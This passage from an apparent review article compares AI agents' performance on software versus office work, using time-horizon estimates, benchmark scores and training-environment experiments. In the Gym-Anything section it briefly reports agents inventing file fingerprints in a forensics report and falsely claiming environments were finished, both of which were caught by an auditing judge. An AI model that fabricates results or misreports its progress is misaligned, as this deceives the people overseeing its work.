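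The reward also encouraged effort. Attempts that met fewer than half of a task's criteria earned some credit for making tool calls, finishing normally and using several different tools, which guaranteed a reward of up to 0.40. An agent that gave up less often would therefore do better in training, and probably on unfamiliar tests too. In an earlier set of results, the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from starting and finishing more tasks.

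Both Surge AI experiments report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but their gains can't be compared fairly because the models and training methods differed. Office practice raised one model's score by 5.8 points from 20.5%, and coding practice raised the other's by 4.7 points from 60.1%. The office gain is slightly larger in points, but the coding model had fewer problems left to solve. As a share of the problems each model had previously failed, the coding gain is larger, at 12% compared with 7%. A fair comparison would need two copies of the same model, as in the controlled experiment described earlier.

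### What the agents do differently

Records of the agents' attempts offer some evidence about what carries over. In the office experiment, Mehta and colleagues compared the model before and after training on all 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. The share of retrieved information that it had already looked up fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and it added an average of 112 lines of code per problem, down from 416. The office graders inspected only the final result and never required a software test, so the more frequent testing is a change in behaviour outside the training domain.

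The explanation for the change is more speculative. Mehta and colleagues argue that the agent learned to set the right goals, keep an accurate picture of its work, keep to the task while fixing problems and verify the result. In one office task, the original model read a spreadsheet's formulas as missing data, while the trained one reopened the file to get the calculated values. Paying attention to what a file contains is also useful in coding. But the researchers found these patterns by examining tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved, where the trained model will nearly always seem to have better habits.

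Mehta and colleagues give a similar account in Surge AI's coding study. Half of the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so many failures were close to success. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model covered the whole specification, wrote tests based on the requirements and took care not to break existing functions. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned how to finish work. The higher scores are measured, but this explanation of them also comes from selected examples.

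The smaller agents kept track of their work less consistently. When Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify failed attempts, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of WebShop failures for agents trained there, but 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. An agent may need to know an environment before it can tell which details are worth remembering. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the agents forgot things overall.

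How well an agent recovers from errors also seems to depend on what it practised. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained on SearchQA and one trained in ALFWorld both failed at first. The SearchQA agent then made its searches more specific until it found the answer, while the ALFWorld agent kept repeating nearly the same search.

Knowledge of an interface's details transfers least reliably, though those details matter less when the new interface resembles the old one, as with the coding harnesses. None of these experiments measures professional knowledge on its own. Learning to repair software seems unlikely to teach an agent the tax treatment of a lease, but most of the tests supply the information an agent needs or let it search for some.

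Standards of good work are even harder to study, because the tests here score only what their graders can check. An agent that has learned to check its work might notice a missing clause in a contract, but it may still be unable to judge whether the terms are good.

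## How uneven agents' abilities are, and what else could explain it

If practice carries over only partly between kinds of work, agents should do best at the work they practise most. Checking this requires a measure that can compare ability at software with ability at office work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

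### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons mainly from benchmark scores that others had already published. It assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks it averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, as this slope implies. When only an overall score is available for a benchmark, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and calculates the horizon that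 would produce that score.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubles about every 20 months |

If horizons double every four months, a fifty-fold gap puts computer use about two years behind software and mathematics. A head start in training could explain a gap like this. If developers had kept concentrating on software, it should also have pulled further ahead. METR found no clear sign of that, but the growth rates are too rough to rule it out.

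The horizon estimates are also rough. For computer use, METR had only overall scores and took the human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. *How to game the METR plot* points out that even METR's software suite had just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place. If the horizon in either domain were off by a factor of two or three, the gap between them would still be large. The choice of domains is a more serious limitation, because it leaves out most of the skills used in management and nursing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

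Agents have improved in both domains since then, though METR has not repeated the comparison. In software, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. In computer use, the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40% of the tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, according to Epoch AI. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a revised version, according to a copy of the official results on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. With METR's usual slope, that rise corresponds to a horizon about 13 times longer.

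Longer computer tasks are still much harder. If every task in *OSWorld 2.0* took the median time of 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% would mean a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's list has no software horizon for Opus 4.8, but GPT-5, an older model, could handle software tasks almost seven times as long. This crude comparison suggests that the gap between computer use and software tasks has not closed.

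### Autonomy by kind of work

Wang and colleagues object to using human time to measure a task's complexity because it mixes the task's difficulty with differences between the people doing it. They count steps instead. A language model groups the low-level actions in the record of an agent's attempt, such as clicks, into steps with a purpose, such as "adjust title fonts and sizes", and then groups those into larger steps, such as editing a slide's layout. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains.

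An agent's autonomy level is the highest task complexity at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 82% of three-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. With a threshold of 80%, its autonomy level is three.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to the available records from their 43 benchmarks. Agents did well in software engineering, but their success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. They were more autonomous in design work. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so we can't tell from these data how agents would handle complex work in most occupations.

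By type of skill, agents did best at mental work and producing output. They did worse at finding information and coordinating with others, even on simple tasks. Coordination is rare in the benchmarks, so that weakness fits the training explanation. The weakness at finding information is harder to reconcile with it, because that skill is common in both the benchmarks and the disclosed training tasks.

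This measure can confuse differences between domains with differences between agents, because the records for each benchmark tend to come from different models and harnesses. To check the step counts, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases. The results give a useful rough picture of where agents fail, but only weak evidence about why they fail.

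### Scores under different rules

Three other benchmarks cover a wider range of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete projects collected from freelancers, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built from duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI. In one task, a reporter's assistant has to compare several years of water-quality data with official limits. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 simpler jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

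| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | The repair passes every test |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | The result passes every checkpoint |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% | People judge the work at least as good as a professional's |
| GDPval | 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | The work beats or ties with an expert's |
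| JobBench | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.9% | Each group of linked criteria counts only if all of them pass |
| UpBench | November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | The work meets every critical and important criterion |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking domains. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench, although both test professional work. Strict scoring can also make a capable agent look weak. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each one would pass all 27 only 44% of the time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point means the same improvement. The gap between 60% and 70% on one test may therefore be larger or smaller than the same gap on another. Several of these models are also no longer the newest.

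Comparing domains within one benchmark avoids some of these problems. UpBench tested the same agents in eight categories under the same completion rule. The middle column shows the share of jobs that Claude Sonnet 4 had completed after an expert explained what was wrong and it tried again.

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 after feedback | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 68% | 84% | 53% |
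| Data science | 64% | 93% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 60% | 30% |
| Writing | 51% | 61% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 47% | 7% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% | 21% |
| Administrative support | 21% | 27% | 6% |
| Translation | 17% | 33% | 8% |

Software ranks at the top and office work well below, roughly as the training explanation predicts. Some categories are small, with 14 jobs in data science and 12 in translation, so their exact ranks are uncertain.

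JobBench gives a different order. These are the scores of its two best setups, each a model in its developer's own coding harness.

| Occupations | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| Office and administration | 47.8 | 42.6 |
| Architecture and engineering | 46.6 | 40.9 |
| Business and finance | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| Computing and mathematics | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Management | 38.8 | 30.5 |
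| Others | 46.3 | 46.5 |

Computing ranks second to last for both models. The scores come from 65 tasks, or about nine per group on average, so a few tasks could change the order. Like the rest of the benchmark, the computing tasks involve reading and reconciling documents rather than repairing software, so a model could be excellent at programming and have no advantage on them. The training explanation is mostly about skills, and an occupation is a poor guide to the skills a task needs.

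### The common factor

Agents' abilities are uneven, but they are also correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of that variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

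Abilities can be uneven even when they share a strong common factor. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on legal work. One component accounts for all the variation, yet the legal score is always half the coding score. Krakauer (2026) makes a related point about psychology in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In that field, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

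The example also shows that two abilities can rise together without one helping the other if developers work on both. Newer models generally use more computing power and better data, which improves most scores at once. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that correlations look higher when the models span many years. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The component analysis also filled in missing scores using scores from similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

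Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise everything together. The training mixture would then have little effect on a model's relative strengths. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds, so the first component isn't evidence for one over the other.

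Epoch AI's second component is smaller and only borderline significant. It gives high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes it as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not invested as much.

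This fits the idea that developers' choices shape agents' ability profiles, though software repair is not among the most heavily weighted benchmarks. Anthropic's training on coding may have carried over to office software, or Anthropic may have trained on office software directly, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Newer results are similar. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with separate indices for software and mathematics. In most generations, Claude models have been better at software than their general index predicts. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their general index.

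These indices can't show what all developers neglect. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a score as depending on a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D, through a curve that rises with C − D. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from language models' average performance. If every developer trained heavily on coding and barely on legal work, the legal benchmarks would get higher difficulty estimates, and no model would appear weak at law. For similar reasons, the indices can't show whether software has improved faster than mathematics over the years.

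Researchers don't agree on the number of common factors either. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on profiling AI systems, contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It argues that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people. If agents' weak spots are in work that no benchmark covers, no analysis of benchmarks will find a factor for them.

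### Longer and harder tasks

METR's comparison is strong evidence that, at least in 2025, task length alone did not explain why agents did worse at office work. If it had, agents would have done equally well at tasks of equal length in any domain. The best agents failed more than half of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which took people a median of about 112 seconds, but could complete about half of software tasks that took people 100 minutes.

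Project length probably explains more of the low score on the Remote Labor Index. With METR's usual slope, an agent with GPT-5's software horizon would complete about 20% of software tasks that take 11.5 hours, the median length of the index's projects. The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, so length could account for much of the shortfall but not all of it. This calculation extends the curve well beyond the horizon and treats every project as if it had the median length.

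Tasks can also be harder without being longer. JobBench has an easy set that covers the same occupations but has fewer conflicts between files and requires no web search. Scores on the easy set were 26 to 31 points higher, a larger difference than between most of the occupation groups. A domain's average score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

No measure of difficulty works in every domain. METR found that the length of a video barely predicts whether models can answer questions about it, and that the price of a freelance software job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Researchers could instead measure how hard tasks are for models, but that depends partly on what the models have practised. A domain may seem unusually hard for agents just because developers have neglected it, so difficulty and training are not fully separate explanations.

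### Reading screens instead of text

Agents may be weak at office work because they have to read screenshots and click in the right place. If so, they should do much better when they receive the same kind of work as text. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure as text, METR also found a time horizon about 50 times shorter than in other domains.

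Newer models have largely overcome this problem on short tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on the revised OSWorld in a category that allows neither a text description of the screen nor actions written as code. Agents fail long tasks for other reasons. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the problems in *OSWorld 2.0* are keeping track of constraints, using information from earlier steps, dealing with hidden state and checking results. Agents also earned less than half the credit on JobBench, even though they work mainly with files and shell commands there.

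Screens can still explain individual failures, such as the one involving the drifting pop-up window described earlier, but they no longer look like the main reason for the gap. Since agents can practise reading screens, the improvement on short tasks may itself result from training.

### Missing workplace context

Someone who has worked in an office for years knows which spreadsheet is out of date and which manager dislikes long reports, but an agent usually doesn't. If this missing context explains the gap, the gap should shrink when agents receive all the information they need, and people without that context should struggle too.

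Benchmarks already remove much of this disadvantage. Mazeika and colleagues obtained the brief and input files from the professional who had done each project, and checked that these were sufficient. Yi and colleagues had experts check whether each job post contained enough information. Agents still did badly on many of these jobs.

UpBench offers another test of whether agents mainly lack information, because an expert tells the agent what it missed. One round of feedback rescued half of Claude Sonnet 4's failed software jobs but only about 8% of its failed administrative ones. If missing information were the main problem, one would expect feedback to help more with administrative work. However, the rate for engineering jobs was similarly low, at 9%, and not every failed job got a second attempt.

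Missing context probably matters more outside benchmarks. METR compares its software tasks to work by a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It also found that agents do worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. Software engineers rely on context as well, so benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are in both domains.

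### Noisy and uneven grading

Grading could create a gap between agents' coding and office work scores by wrongly failing good office work or passing poor code. In either case, the gap should shrink when researchers grade both kinds of work with equal care. Some evidence from software supports this explanation. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites an estimate that flaws in widely used benchmarks can misstate agents' performance by up to 100%.

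The office graders are stricter, though not necessarily wrong. JobBench groups related criteria and gives no credit for a group if the agent fails any one of them. An agent that meets each of five independent criteria 90% of the time would earn credit for the group only 59% of the time. Li and colleagues report that 95.4% of the criteria were met in at least one run, so few are impossible. But they had removed tasks on which the runs together met too few criteria, which guarantees a high figure. Two AI judges gave average scores within 0.7 points of each other, but they could share the same mistakes.

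High agreement between human graders can also mislead. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but that is easy to achieve when almost every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence for the low scores, though they may well be right.

UpBench shows how differences in grading can be mistaken for differences in ability across domains. One group of experts wrote the criteria and graded the work in software, data science and engineering, and a second group did so for the other five categories. Agents scored highest in the technical group's three categories. They may be better at technical work, or the technical experts may have written easier criteria. Having some experts from each group grade the other's jobs would help distinguish between these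 explanations.

### Chosen and leaked benchmarks

Coding scores could also be high because the test problems, or close copies, ended up in the training data. Leaked tests would raise scores on published problems but help little with new ones, whereas practice at coding should help with both. METR includes private tasks in its software tests and still measures long time horizons. Leaks may inflate some scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of software's lead.

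The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which rules out most direct leaks and might contribute to its low scores. It also differs from the coding benchmarks in length, subject and grading, so it is unknown how much privacy contributes, if at all.

The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to score, and METR notes that they may also pick domains where they expect progress soon. Epoch AI suspects the opposite bias, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention. For office work, one could argue that the gap with coding is tiny or huge, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 matches or beats experts on most GDPval tasks but earns well under half the credit on JobBench.

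### Tools built for code

Agents do most of their work through a harness, and the leading harnesses began as coding tools. If harnesses explain the gap, changing the harness should change a model's relative strengths without further training. JobBench tests this directly by running the same models in several harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 30.6 in OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

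Changing the harness can change an agent's ability profile even when its average stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.7 overall in Claude Code and 36.6 in OpenClaw. But its computing score fell from 38.0 in Claude Code to 25.0 in OpenClaw, while its score in the group of smaller occupations rose from 30.0 to 43.2. Part of this difference is chance, because each group has so few tasks, but the results still suggest that a profile doesn't depend on the model alone. Harness and training may also be linked, since Anthropic could have trained its models to work in Claude Code.

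A missing tool can make a job nearly impossible. UpBench's agents couldn't access the web, yet the most common job in sales and marketing was finding sales leads. GPT-5's 7% in that category is therefore weak evidence of how well training had prepared it for sales. Missing tools are a less convincing explanation for low scores on JobBench, where agents could run commands, edit files and browse the web. Claude Opus 4.7 still earned less than half the credit there in every group except the arts.

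### Private training mixtures

None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence, and several probably act together. A simple model shows why more benchmark scores would not be enough to separate them from training. Suppose model m's score in domain d is

S = A_m + B_d + γ w_md + noise

where A_m is the model's general ability, B_d is how easy the domain is under the available tools and graders, w_md is the domain's share of the model's training, and γ is the effect of that share. If all developers give coding 60% of training and legal work 5%, the training term is the same for every model. A 30-point gap between coding and legal work could come entirely from B_d, entirely from training, or from any combination. Adding a hundred more models with the same mixture would not help.

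Comparing developers can help show whether training mixtures explain agents' uneven abilities only if outsiders know those mixtures. Claude's relative strength in software suggests that Anthropic trains more on software than other developers do, but using the scores to infer the mixture and then the mixture to explain the scores would be circular. Developers also differ in their pretraining data and harnesses, which could explain some of the differences in scores.

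Comparing closely related models removes some of these differences. In JobBench, GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for coding, scored 24.1 in computing, compared with 31.6 for the general version in the same harness. The gap was wider in business and finance, at 19.0 compared with 30.1. Training for code could explain the smaller gap in computing, but one wouldn't expect it to lower the computing score. In management, the specialised model was 11.8 points behind in one harness and 1.1 behind in another. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed in training, so even this comparison can't measure the effect of the training mixture.

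Low scores may also lead to more training, if developers focus on the work their models do badly. Li and colleagues found that models' scores on occupations in JobBench had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with the number of research papers about agents for each occupation. The correlation with the number of startups was −0.34. Papers and startups are not training data, but if developers behave similarly, a domain could receive a lot of training and still have low scores. The correlation between training and scores would then hide a real benefit from training.

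Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they are unlikely to have practised, to see whether their scores still follow general capability. If they did, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI acknowledges that this test is difficult to design, because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training and so can't tell what is unusual for it.

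## What happens when missing kinds of work are added to training

Experiments that change the training mixture can show how much it matters, which comparing existing models can't do. If the weak claim is right, practice at a neglected kind of work should raise scores on it by more than an equal amount of other practice would. Several groups have recently added such practice, and scores rose each time, but few of the experiments compared it with other practice.

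### Finding out what an agent lacks

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that identifies why an agent fails and creates practice targeting those causes. The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the 164 airline and retail tasks in the customer-service test Tau2-Bench.

The agent attempts the tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, lists the abilities that the tasks seem to need, and marks whether each attempt shows, lacks or doesn't need each ability. The system keeps an ability if it is missing from at least 10% of all failed attempts and, among the attempts that need it, is missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes.

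Suppose 100 attempts fail. In 60 of them, the agent needed to check a refund policy, and it skipped the check in 36 of those 60, or 60%. Among 40 successful attempts that seemed to need the same check, it skipped the check in four, or 10%. The system keeps this ability because it is missing from 36% of all failures and the gap between the two rates is 50 points. Comparing failures with successes guards against mistakes in the labels. An agent can't succeed without a necessary ability, so if the ability often seems to be missing from successful attempts, the language model has probably misjudged what the tasks need.

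Three abilities appeared in all ten repetitions of this analysis: reading structured records correctly, finishing every part of a request, and checking that an action is allowed. A fourth, giving tools the right inputs, appeared in eight. In one failure, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and change a third, but the agent cancelled only the first and said goodbye. In another, the agent sent a refund to a gift card when the customer had asked for it on a credit card.

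For each ability, a language model writes a new environment with the benchmark's tool formats but different customers, records and requests. The model is instructed to write tasks that the agent solves 30% to 60% of the time, so that most groups of attempts include both better and worse ones to compare. The system then uses GRPO to train a separate adapter for each ability. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Finally, the system trains a gate that picks one adapter for each token the agent writes.

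Kang and colleagues compared this with other methods that had the same training budget.

| Method | Tau2-Bench tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on varied public records of agents | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own environment | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning in general-purpose generated environments | 38.4 |
| Descriptions of the missing abilities in the prompt | 39.6 |
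| Reinforcement learning on one missing ability | 40.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on all four, in one adapter | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all four, in separate adapters with a gate | 48.2 |

The full system solved 25 more tasks than the original model. Kang and colleagues repeated the test three times with random sampling and found a similar gain, from 32.1% to 46.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Targeted practice also beat general practice, as expected under the weak claim about training, but practice on a single ability led to only about three more solved tasks than practice in the general-purpose environments.

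Most of the advantage appeared only when each ability had its own adapter. Training one adapter on all four abilities added 8.0 points, barely more than training on one. The abilities may have interfered with each other, or each may have received too little practice because all four shared a fixed training budget. Adding missing tasks to a model's ordinary training mixture is more like training the single adapter, so developers who do this may gain less than 15.3 points.

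The practice was also aimed at Tau2-Bench specifically, since the missing abilities were identified from failures on that test. On ToolSandBox, another test of tool use, the agent trained for Tau2-Bench got perfect scores in 20 of 129 scenarios, compared with 19 before training. Its average partial credit rose from 0.411 to 0.482. Training aimed at ToolSandBox produced 26 perfect scores and an average of 0.552. Training for Tau2-Bench therefore gave about half as large a gain in partial credit on ToolSandBox, but hardly any gain in perfect scores.

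The software experiment is a cleaner test because the diagnosis and practice used tasks separate from the benchmark. The same model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 26.0% to 41.0%, compared with 32.6% for a training method designed for software agents. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gained less, from 68.0% to 73.2%. A model can therefore have gaps that more of the same practice doesn't fill efficiently, even in a domain that developers train on heavily.

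### A shop written by experts

Developers can also pay experts to write the missing tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that Surge AI built this way. The agent works on the support desk of a fictional computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies.

The records are awkward in some of the ways real ones are. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search tool returned its maximum of ten results, which went back only to 18 November, and the model treated them as the complete list. A person would probably find exactly ten results suspicious and ask for the next page.

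For each task, experts wrote a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria for a good answer. One criterion might be that the agent recognizes that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A language model judges whether each criterion is met. In training, the reward is the share of criteria met. In testing, an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each.

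| Test | What it involves | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 held-back tasks | The same shop | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | Customer service for another shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| BFCL, parallel | Several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL, simple | A single function call | 91.5 | 93.5 |

Retail customer service is close to the training tasks, but Toolathlon is not, since it includes jobs such as managing servers and grading coursework. Much of the gain on Toolathlon was in reliability. The model solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, and 38 at least once, up from 32.

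Training GLM 4.6 in one shop helped it with quite different work, and by more than Xi and colleagues' results with agents trained in household and crafting games would suggest. GLM 4.6 is about fifty times the size of the largest of those agents, which may explain some of the difference. The tests here also have more in common, because they all involve calling functions.

Mehta and colleagues believe the gains carried over because the environment is realistic, varied and written by experts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training another copy of the model on a cruder version of the shop or on an equal number of coding tasks. They list the first comparison as future work. Surge AI sells environments, so it would benefit if developers concluded that quality matters most.

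### Relying on a model as the judge

Rubrics let developers train agents on work that has no single right answer, but the quality of the training depends on how reliably the judge scores the answers. For CORECRAFT, Surge AI uses narrow, factual criteria to keep the judge reliable, but reports no comparison with human graders. Partial credit can also give a high reward to an answer with a serious error. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria earns a reward of 0.9, even if the one it misses is whether the customer should get a refund.

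In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) compared their judge with people on 60 attempts at tasks in ordinary software. The judge works through a checklist and receives facts that the agent can't see, for example that the flights in a log total 135 minutes.

| Grader | Agreement with people on pass or fail |
|---|---|
| Model with a checklist and hidden facts | 93.3% |
| Model asked directly for a verdict | 81.7% |
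| Checking programs written by a model | 43.3% |

The 93.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the agent in this comparison passes about 23% of the benchmark's tasks. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would therefore agree with people roughly three-quarters of the time. More surprisingly, most of the bad checking programs couldn't read the files that the tasks produced. Office work rarely comes with the ready-made tests that software repair has, and models don't yet seem to write such tests reliably without help.

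The judge also looks for cheating. In a digital forensics task, an agent followed the right procedure but invented the file fingerprints in its report, and the judge reduced its score to zero. Across about 3,000 attempts, the judge flagged high-scoring work for cheating 21 times, and 15 of those flags were correct. The judge can therefore catch some cheating, but these figures don't measure how much it misses.

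### Environments built by agents

Experts are slow and expensive, so several groups have had agents build environments instead. In *Gym-Anything*, a coding agent installs an application, loads realistic data and takes screenshots as evidence that everything works. A second agent inspects the evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues added this audit because the first agent often claimed to have finished when it had used placeholder data or left the application on a set-up screen.

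An agent then writes roughly five tasks for each application, and a cheaper model uses them as examples to write roughly 75 more. With the examples, 88.9% of the generated tasks started in the right state, compared with 55.2% without them. After filtering, the collection had 12,103 tasks in 200 applications, covering fields such as medicine, engineering and finance.

Even so, the method has to leave out much of the software that people use at work. Aggarwal and colleagues started with about 16,600 applications, ranked by estimated economic value. Only about 3,400 were free, had a graphical interface and could run without an online account or special hardware. The researchers replaced some of the others with similar free programs, so an agent might practise on a free accounting package while its eventual users all have a commercial one.

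Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on successful attempts by the much larger Kimi K2.5 raised the smaller model's pass rate on held-back tasks from 1.6% to 4.4%. Its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100.

To see how well the model handled unfamiliar software, Aggarwal and colleagues trained other copies on only 50 or 100 of the 200 applications. Training on 50 raised the average score from 16.7 to 24.2 in those applications, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 in the rest. In the applications they had trained on, the copies achieved 65% to 87% of the gain from training on all 200, compared with 22% to 27% in unfamiliar ones.

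This is good evidence for the weak claim, because the tasks came from the same process and had the same kind of grader. The small model learned mostly about the applications it practised on. It also learned something from the other applications, since training on the subset didn't give the full gain even in familiar software.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated far more environments, 1,978 in all, each with a database and a set of tools. An agent collects data from the web on a chosen theme, such as flight booking, and a coding agent writes the tools and tests for them. A tool needs to pass only a little over half of its tests to be kept, so some environments may behave incorrectly. The tasks require long chains of tool calls, and a task is kept only if an agent succeeds at it at least twice in five tries. This removes broken tasks, but also good ones that are too hard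 for that agent.

Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen models on 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, then trained them with reinforcement learning. As they increased the number of environments from zero to 1,978, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5, with smaller gains after about 500 environments. But 18.4 matches the untrained Qwen3-8B's average on those tests, so part of the rise may come from imitating the stronger model. Half of the gain came from a web search test, where the score rose from 7 to 47.

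A larger version, with 14 billion parameters, also improved unevenly. Dong and colleagues tested it on MCP-Mark, in which agents use real software. Its score rose from 9.5 to 38.1 on tasks with Postgres, a database program, but stayed at 4.4 on GitHub and reached only 3.6 on Notion, a note-taking application. The training environments were all built around databases, so its score rose most on the tasks that most resembled them.

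Dong and colleagues also tried to direct practice at the model's weaknesses. An agent examined the trained model's failures on new tasks, identified the environments where the model did worst, and wrote guidelines for more tasks there. Two rounds of this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's Postgres score from 29.5 to 38.1 and its score on BFCL-V4, the function-calling test, from 52.4 to 55.8. However, it is unclear how much the diagnosis helped, because there was no comparison with two more rounds of ordinary practice. *TRACE* provides better evidence for choosing practice by ability, because the alternatives it was compared with had the same budget.

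### A hundred thousand office tasks

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focused on office work. The team, at IQuest Research, generated 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations from descriptions of jobs, lists of skills and examples of real professional documents.

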